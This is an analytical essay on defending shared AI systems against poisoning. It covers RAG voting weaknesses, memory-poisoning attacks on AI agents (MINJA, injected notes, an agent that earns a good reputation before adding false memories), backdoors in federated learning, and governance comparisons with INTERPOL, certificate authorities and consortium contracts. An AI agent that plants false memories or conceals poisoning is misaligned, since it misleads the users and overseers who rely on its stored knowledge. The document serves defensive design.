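Suppose five institutions answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

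10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Voting has cut the error rate from 20 per cent to about 6. But if three of the five copied their answer from the same source, they are right or wrong together and always form the majority, so the error rate goes back to 20 per cent.

| Five institutions | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| All independent | 5.8% |
| Two copy the same source | 10.4% |
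| Three copy the same source | 20% |
| Two always give the same wrong answer, three are honest and independent | 48.8% |

In the last row the attackers are a minority, as SecureCollaRAG requires, but they win whenever even one honest institution makes a mistake. The calculation is for a simple vote. SecureCollaRAG also uses wording and past reliability, so it might do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against attackers who coordinate.

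Copying is common among honest institutions. Several clinics may take a dose from one manufacturer's leaflet, and national police databases may all hold the same INTERPOL notice. Patil counts two sources as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, even when both got it from one original decision. Comparing such sources can catch someone who alters one of the copies, but not a mistake in the original. A consortium can reduce the problem by recording where each institution got a claim and counting claims with the same origin only once.

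### A true fact that only one member has

Voting can also suppress correct information. Suppose one children's hospital discovers that the usual dose is dangerous for patients with a rare condition, while the other clinics still post the old guideline. The hospital's warning looks like the supplier's lie, because in both cases one member contradicts all the others.

Under RobustRAG's default settings for short answers, if all ten passages produce an answer, the software keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, so it would drop a warning that appears once. If the other nine passages produce no answer, the software keeps the single answer, even if it is a lie.

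SecureCollaRAG might penalise a specialist hospital repeatedly. Low scores for its unusual documents would reduce its reliability, which would count against its next documents. Wang and colleagues gave the institutions different kinds of data, and honest ones kept high scores on average, but one specialist hospital could still have a low score.

Apple once proposed a stricter rule than a majority vote. In August 2021 it announced a system that would check photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage against digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Critics feared that a government would press its national child-safety organisation to add fingerprints of political images, which would expose the people who had them. Apple said it would use only fingerprints submitted by at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions. It dropped the plan in December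 2022 after strong criticism over privacy, so the rule was never tested in use.

Invented numbers can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of requiring two organisations to list an image. If each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to add a particular image, and the pressures are independent, the chance that both do is 4 per cent. If the two governments work together, it could be as high as 20 per cent, so using organisations in different jurisdictions helps only if their governments don't cooperate on the matter. The requirement also leaves out genuine images. If each organisation knows of 80 per cent of them, with random overlap, the shared list contains only 64 per cent.

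That drawback may be acceptable when a false entry could lead to a police investigation. In the guideline library, it would make sense to require a second, unconnected institution to confirm a dose above the usual range before the system shows it. A warning that a dose is dangerous should appear at once, marked as unconfirmed, because checking a false warning takes a doctor a few minutes, while a patient could die if the system hides a true one.

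### Shared memory for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or email, often save notes and look them up later. This works much like RAG, except that agents add entries during normal use and no editor reviews them. *SMSR* (2026) notes that when one memory serves many users, a single user's conversations can affect the answers everyone else gets. It cites an attack called MINJA that succeeded in planting entries in shared memory about 98 per cent of the time.

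The clinics could run into this problem if they shared a scheduling or prescribing agent. A supplier's representative might mention the false dose in a conversation, and the agent might save it as a fact. Write permissions on the guideline library would not help, because the representative never posted anything there.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do not cover memory poisoning. A harmless-looking note can cause damage weeks later, when the agent retrieves it for another user.

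Some published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many assume direct access to the agent or its memory. Another attack, which works through malicious web pages, needs the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it. But direct access is a more realistic assumption for an insider, since a consortium member may already have it.

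Reputation scores can fail as a defence because an attacker can earn a good one. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes an agent that behaves well for a long time and then begins to add false memories, and calls this the hardest kind of attack to detect. A shared memory should therefore record which user or document each note came from. An agent using the memory should ask for confirmation before acting on another user's note if the action could cause serious harm, whatever that user's reputation.

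## Choosing safeguards for a shared system: police vetting and AI defences compared

INTERPOL relies mainly on people who read individual requests, and on a commission that can delete an entry afterwards. AI consortia rely more on calculations that limit one member's effect on the joint model. The table compares the two, and includes shared knowledge bases where they differ from joint training.

| Safeguard | INTERPOL | AI consortia | Stronger |
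|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Countries join, and each runs its own bureau | Members choose their partners and can demand audits first | AI consortia |
| Checks before effect | Staff review Red Notices first, but diffusions and messages can arrive unreviewed | Software can test updates, but few platforms include such tests | INTERPOL, for Red Notices |
| Limits on one member's influence | None on most requests | Equal weights, clipping and robust aggregation | AI consortia |
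| Corroboration | Court papers, asylum decisions and other bureaus' files | Comparison with other members' updates or documents | INTERPOL, when it asks |
| Deletion | INTERPOL deletes the entry, but national copies can survive | Easy for a document, hard for an update | Knowledge bases, then INTERPOL, then joint models |
| Sanctions | Supervision and suspension, but no expulsion | Suspension or expulsion, if the contract allows it | AI consortia, on paper |
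| Publicity | Some totals, but rarely the names of restricted countries | No common duty to report | INTERPOL, slightly |
| Appeal | The CCF, for the person named | Contract disputes between members, and usually nothing for patients | INTERPOL |

Consortia do not always use their power to decide who joins. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, report that 87 of the 89 healthcare methods they had reviewed did not authenticate the computers taking part. They add that established projects such as MELLODDY enforced their rules through organisational agreements. Once a member of such a project has login details, the software may keep accepting its work after its ethics approval has expired.

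Zhang and colleagues' own platform, FLA³, checks permission again in every round. The server checks that the study's approval is still valid, that the hospital's membership is current, and that its role allows it to train. If any check fails or the information is missing, the server excludes the hospital from that round. It records each decision in a signed log. The platform gave the expected result in all 47 test cases, 19 of which tested its security, and five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia have installed it. But it leaves poisoning to other defences, so a hospital with valid permission could still send a bad update.

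### Where the comparison fails

A single false Red Notice can put someone in jail, however many accurate notices other bureaus issue. When members train a model jointly, averaging their updates dilutes a poisoned one, unless the attacker enlarges it or builds a backdoor that survives later training. Limits on each member's influence are therefore much more useful in joint training than in policing. INTERPOL gave each country a small quota during the Silver Notice pilot, but a quota can't stop a government from targeting an exile with one notice.

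A passage in a shared knowledge base is more like the notice, because it can do harm by itself and contains a claim that a reviewer can read. A clinic consortium that runs a guideline library should therefore borrow from the police procedure by reviewing risky entries before they take effect and telling everyone who relied on an entry when it turns out to be false. It should also give people a way to complain.

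INTERPOL's reviewers can ask about motive and context, such as whether the accused belonged to a party that has just lost power. An aggregation rule processes only numbers, so it cannot distinguish a poisoned update from one that looks odd because the hospital has bought a new scanner. This weakness is partly procedural, since the people who run the consortium can ring the hospital and ask. A dishonest hospital can lie about the scanner, but others can check its claim.

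Consortia have their own advantage, because they can retrain the model without a certain member and compare the results before any patient is affected. INTERPOL cannot test the effect of publishing a notice without risking somebody's arrest.

INTERPOL has no power to expel a country, but a hospital consortium can write expulsion into its contract. The threat of expulsion is weakest against a member whose data nobody else has. If one hospital treats most of the children with a rare tumour, the others may tolerate a lot before excluding it.

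A person named in a notice can go to the CCF, though it works slowly, but a patient whose tumour was missed by a poisoned model usually has no equivalent body and may never find out that the model was at fault. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that, in one hypothetical scenario, poisoning by one institution in a federated pathology network could go undetected for more than a year, partly because privacy rules limit the inspection of each member's data.

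### Certificate authorities: publicity and the threat of exclusion

Web certificates are a useful third case, because browser makers can exclude an offender and anyone can inspect the records. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Certificates are issued by certificate authorities, and a browser accepts one only if it trusts the authority that issued it. An authority can normally issue certificates for websites in any country, so one bad authority endangers users worldwide.

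In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's websites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in weeks before the false Google certificates were discovered but had not told the public. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month of the discovery.

In 2015, staff at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued test certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google noticed them in a public log. After further problems at Symantec, Google made Chrome stop trusting the company's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

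The authority sends each new certificate to a public log, which returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects new public certificates without such timestamps, so an authority cannot keep a false certificate secret if it wants Chrome to accept it. Cryptographic links between the entries expose any attempt to remove one later. Website owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

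Google can exclude a certificate authority without proving that it lied. Under the policy described in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Google announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary by default. The Stack's *Untrusted Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese Hungarian CAs* reports that Google cited "a pattern of compliance failures" and the two authorities' unkept promises to improve. INTERPOL, by contrast, starts by presuming good faith.

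The log also made the exclusion less disruptive. According to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the change did not affect certificates with a log timestamp from 31 July 2025 or earlier. Websites therefore had 62 days to find another supplier while their existing certificates kept working. The date had to come from the log because a dishonest authority can backdate its own certificates, as the Chinese authority WoSign did before browser makers excluded it in 2016. Since Chrome 127, organisations that still want to trust an excluded authority have been able to install its certificate on their own computers.

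This combination of publicity and exclusion has worked well, but it depends on conditions INTERPOL lacks. A website's owner knows whether it ordered a certificate, while an INTERPOL official may never learn whether an embezzlement charge is genuine. Websites can also buy certificates from another issuer, but nobody else can supply Russia's police files. Logs also do not prevent harm, since an attacker may use a false certificate before anyone notices it.

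Browser makers are not neutral either. Google runs a certificate authority and appears in Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes*, which lists planned changes to the Firefox browser's trust settings. A loss of trust need not be a punishment, since some of these changes restrict certificates to the purposes their owners still maintain them for.

INTERPOL could not publish every notice, because that would warn real fugitives and damage the reputations of innocent people. But the countries that receive notices are in much the same position as browser makers, who don't need certificate authorities' consent to exclude one of them. A long suspension at INTERPOL needs the approval of a committee drawn from its members. If a large group of receiving countries announced that they would not act on one bureau's requests without extra evidence, that bureau would lose much of its power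 without any vote.

Britain already applies different arrest rules to different countries. A British parliamentary committee, quoted by Magri and colleagues, has also urged governments to work with partners to "track and expose" political Red Notices. Joint action by governments would create diplomatic trouble and could itself become political, so they would need to publish their criteria and apply them to allies as well.

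### What real consortium agreements contain

Most EU research projects must have a consortium agreement, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026). A group of research organisations maintains DESCA, a model contract for these agreements. Version 2.1 is now available, but the terms below come from version 2.0, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024).

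If the members find that one of them has breached the agreement, that member has 30 days to remedy the breach. If it fails to do so and the breach is substantial, the others can declare it in default and end its participation. The accused member cannot veto any of these decisions. It may vote on whether it is in default, but it loses its vote once the others decide that it is.

The procedure is too slow for poisoning. A vote in writing needs a response period of at least ten days, so two votes and the 30 days allowed for a remedy between them take about 50 days. The members may skip the 30 days if the breach is beyond remedy, which poisoning might be, but the two votes would still take about 20 days. Under the clauses on breach and voting, nobody can suspend a member immediately. DESCA's example of a breach is improper implementation of the project, and 30 days is a reasonable time to fix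 that.

The liability terms also leave gaps. Members must take reasonable measures to ensure that what they supply is accurate, but they do not guarantee that it is fit for purpose, and recipients are liable for how they use it. The contract caps what members can owe each other, except for deliberate acts and gross negligence. A hospital that could prove deliberate poisoning might therefore recover its full losses. Without proof, it would probably bear most of the cost of harm to its own patients. BioMedAI's *Consortium Agreement*, from a biomedical AI project, uses the same wording on ending a member's participation.

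EUCAIM, a European network for sharing cancer images, can act more directly. It may delay, suspend or revoke a permission if an organisation fails a check or does not supply the required documents (Martínez Martínez, 2025, *EUCAIM’s Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams*). A hospital can support much of its application with declarations from its own data protection officer, but it must provide any ethics approval or privacy assessment that the law requires. EUCAIM also verifies anonymisation and cybersecurity. EUCAIM's *Onboarding Process* lists monitoring and quality assurance among a member's later duties. These checks should keep out careless hospitals, but a dishonest hospital could pass them all.

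Other networks are still writing their rules. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four centres in 2026 to jointly adapt a medical language model for matching patients to clinical trials. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, NCI and the participating sites have been working on a member agreement, and bylaws describing the committees are in progress.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) draws on that network's early work. It requires hospitals to vet people in important roles and to certify high-risk models before joint training, partly by testing how easily someone could attack them. It also identifies a lack of shared accountability between institutions as a major gap. McWeeney considers a malicious individual inside a medical centre unlikely and worries more about partnerships with outside organisations. This view seems reasonable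 and is a good argument for safeguards that also catch honest mistakes.

### Rules for a consortium of twelve hospitals

Suppose twelve hospitals together train a model to find tumours, running one training round a day for 50 days. One is a children's hospital whose scans differ from the others'. No published agreement provides a complete set of rules for them, so this section describes one possible design.

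Before joining the consortium, each hospital provides an independent security audit, names the staff who may send updates, and says who owns it and who supplies its software and labels. Two hospitals turn out to use the same labelling contractor. One dishonest employee there could corrupt both hospitals' data, so the consortium should plan for at least two corrupted members, even if it thinks any hospital is unlikely to be dishonest.

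Planning for more has a price. A trimmed mean has to drop more values, and the error that no method can avoid in the worst case grows, as the diversity bound showed. For twelve hospitals the figures are:

| Dishonest hospitals planned for | Values a trimmed mean keeps | Worst-case minimum error, compared with planning for one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 6 | 5 times |
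| 4 | 4 | 10 times |
| 5 | 2 | 25 times |

The hospitals choose to plan for two. Planning for four would make sense only if they seriously doubted a third of their partners, and in that case they probably should not train a model together.

They then choose a limit on each member's influence. Suppose twelve hospitals have equal weight. Eleven would raise a parameter by 1.0, and the children's hospital would raise it by 3.0. In an attack, two of the eleven send −5.0 instead. The central estimate is 1.0, and centred clipping pulls every value to within 1.0 of it.

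| Rule | No attack | Two hospitals send −5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest hospitals | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Plain average of all twelve | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two from each end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centred clipping | 1.08 | 0.92 |

The trimmed mean gives the better result during the attack, but it discards what is unusual about the children's hospital even when every member is honest. Clipping keeps half of that hospital's difference from the others. The consortium chooses clipping because it expects far more honest rounds than attacks, and because the harm from using the trimmed mean would fall on children. It also tests the model separately on children's scans before release. A consortium with less trustworthy members might well choose the trimmed mean.

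For each round, the consortium also logs who took part, a signed hash of each update, the software version, the version of each hospital's dataset and the resulting joint model. Every hospital keeps a copy of the hashes, so whoever runs the server cannot rewrite them unnoticed. To protect patients' privacy, the server processes the full updates inside trusted hardware and stores them encrypted. Three hospitals each hold part of the key, and any two of them together can decrypt the updates for an investigation.

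The hospitals also need legal permission to investigate. Abtahi and colleagues note that US and European privacy law can allow security monitoring, but that a hospital has to document its reasons and procedures. Doing this is much easier before training than during a dispute, so the consortium agrees at the start that an outside auditor may compare a sample of labels from every member.

Suspension has to be much faster than under DESCA, whose 50-day procedure would take as long as the training. The consortium appoints three duty officers from different hospitals, with at most one from the two hospitals that share a contractor.

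| Action | Who decides | How quickly | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out an update | Software | In the same round | The update fails an agreed test |
| Suspend a hospital for up to seven days | Two of the three duty officers | Within 24 hours | Written reasons, which the hospital sees |
| Extend the suspension | Eight of the eleven other hospitals | Before the seven days end | The hospital's reply and the auditor's first findings |
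| Expel a hospital | Eight of the eleven other hospitals | Within 30 days | Records that prove a breach |

A duty officer does not vote on their own hospital's suspension. A suspension lapses unless the members extend it. An honest hospital that the officers suspend by mistake misses at most seven of the 50 rounds. With eight votes required, two dishonest hospitals could expel an honest one only by persuading six others, and they could not protect each other from expulsion if the rest agreed on it. DESCA's minimum is lower. In a consortium of twelve, eight members make a quorum, and six votes are then enough.

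The consortium should require human approval before software suspends anyone. Experiments with the PoCQ system illustrate why. Abed and colleagues ran five different attacks on a network of 20 members, four of them dishonest, and pooled the results.

| System | Dishonest members excluded at some point | Honest members excluded at some point |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
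| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 |

If those rates applied to the ten honest hospitals here, PoCQ would wrongly exclude one in about half of the consortium's training runs. The two older systems would exclude about three and about five honest hospitals per run. PoCQ also lets a member challenge a vote against its update, which forces the reviewer to reveal the data behind that vote. But it caught fewer dishonest members, and when members' data were uneven, it rejected none of the poisoned updates from the "a little is enough" attack. The limit on influence therefore has to work even when nobody has noticed an attacker.

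Wrongful suspensions can also help attackers by removing honest members. In one PoCQ test, the system expelled six dishonest reviewers but also suspended four honest members. That raised the four remaining attackers' share from a fifth of the network to two-fifths of its active members. The model's accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent, from 77.6 per cent without an attack. The twelve hospitals therefore pause training if more than two members are suspended at once.

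Before release, the consortium trains four more models, each without a different group of three hospitals. Training them takes three times as much computing as the original training, since each uses data from nine of the twelve hospitals. If the joint model misses a kind of tumour that one of the extra models finds, the auditor first examines the data from the group that model left out. The test could still miss a backdoor.

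Patients have no vote, so the contract has to protect them explicitly. Each hospital records which version of the model read each scan. If the consortium withdraws a version, the hospitals must recheck the scans it marked healthy, starting with the kinds of tumour it was most likely to miss, and tell any patient whose result changes. Patients can also complain to a reviewer from outside the consortium, who can order a recheck and award compensation from a fund that all twelve hospitals pay into. Patients therefore don't have to work out which hospital poisoned the model before getting help.
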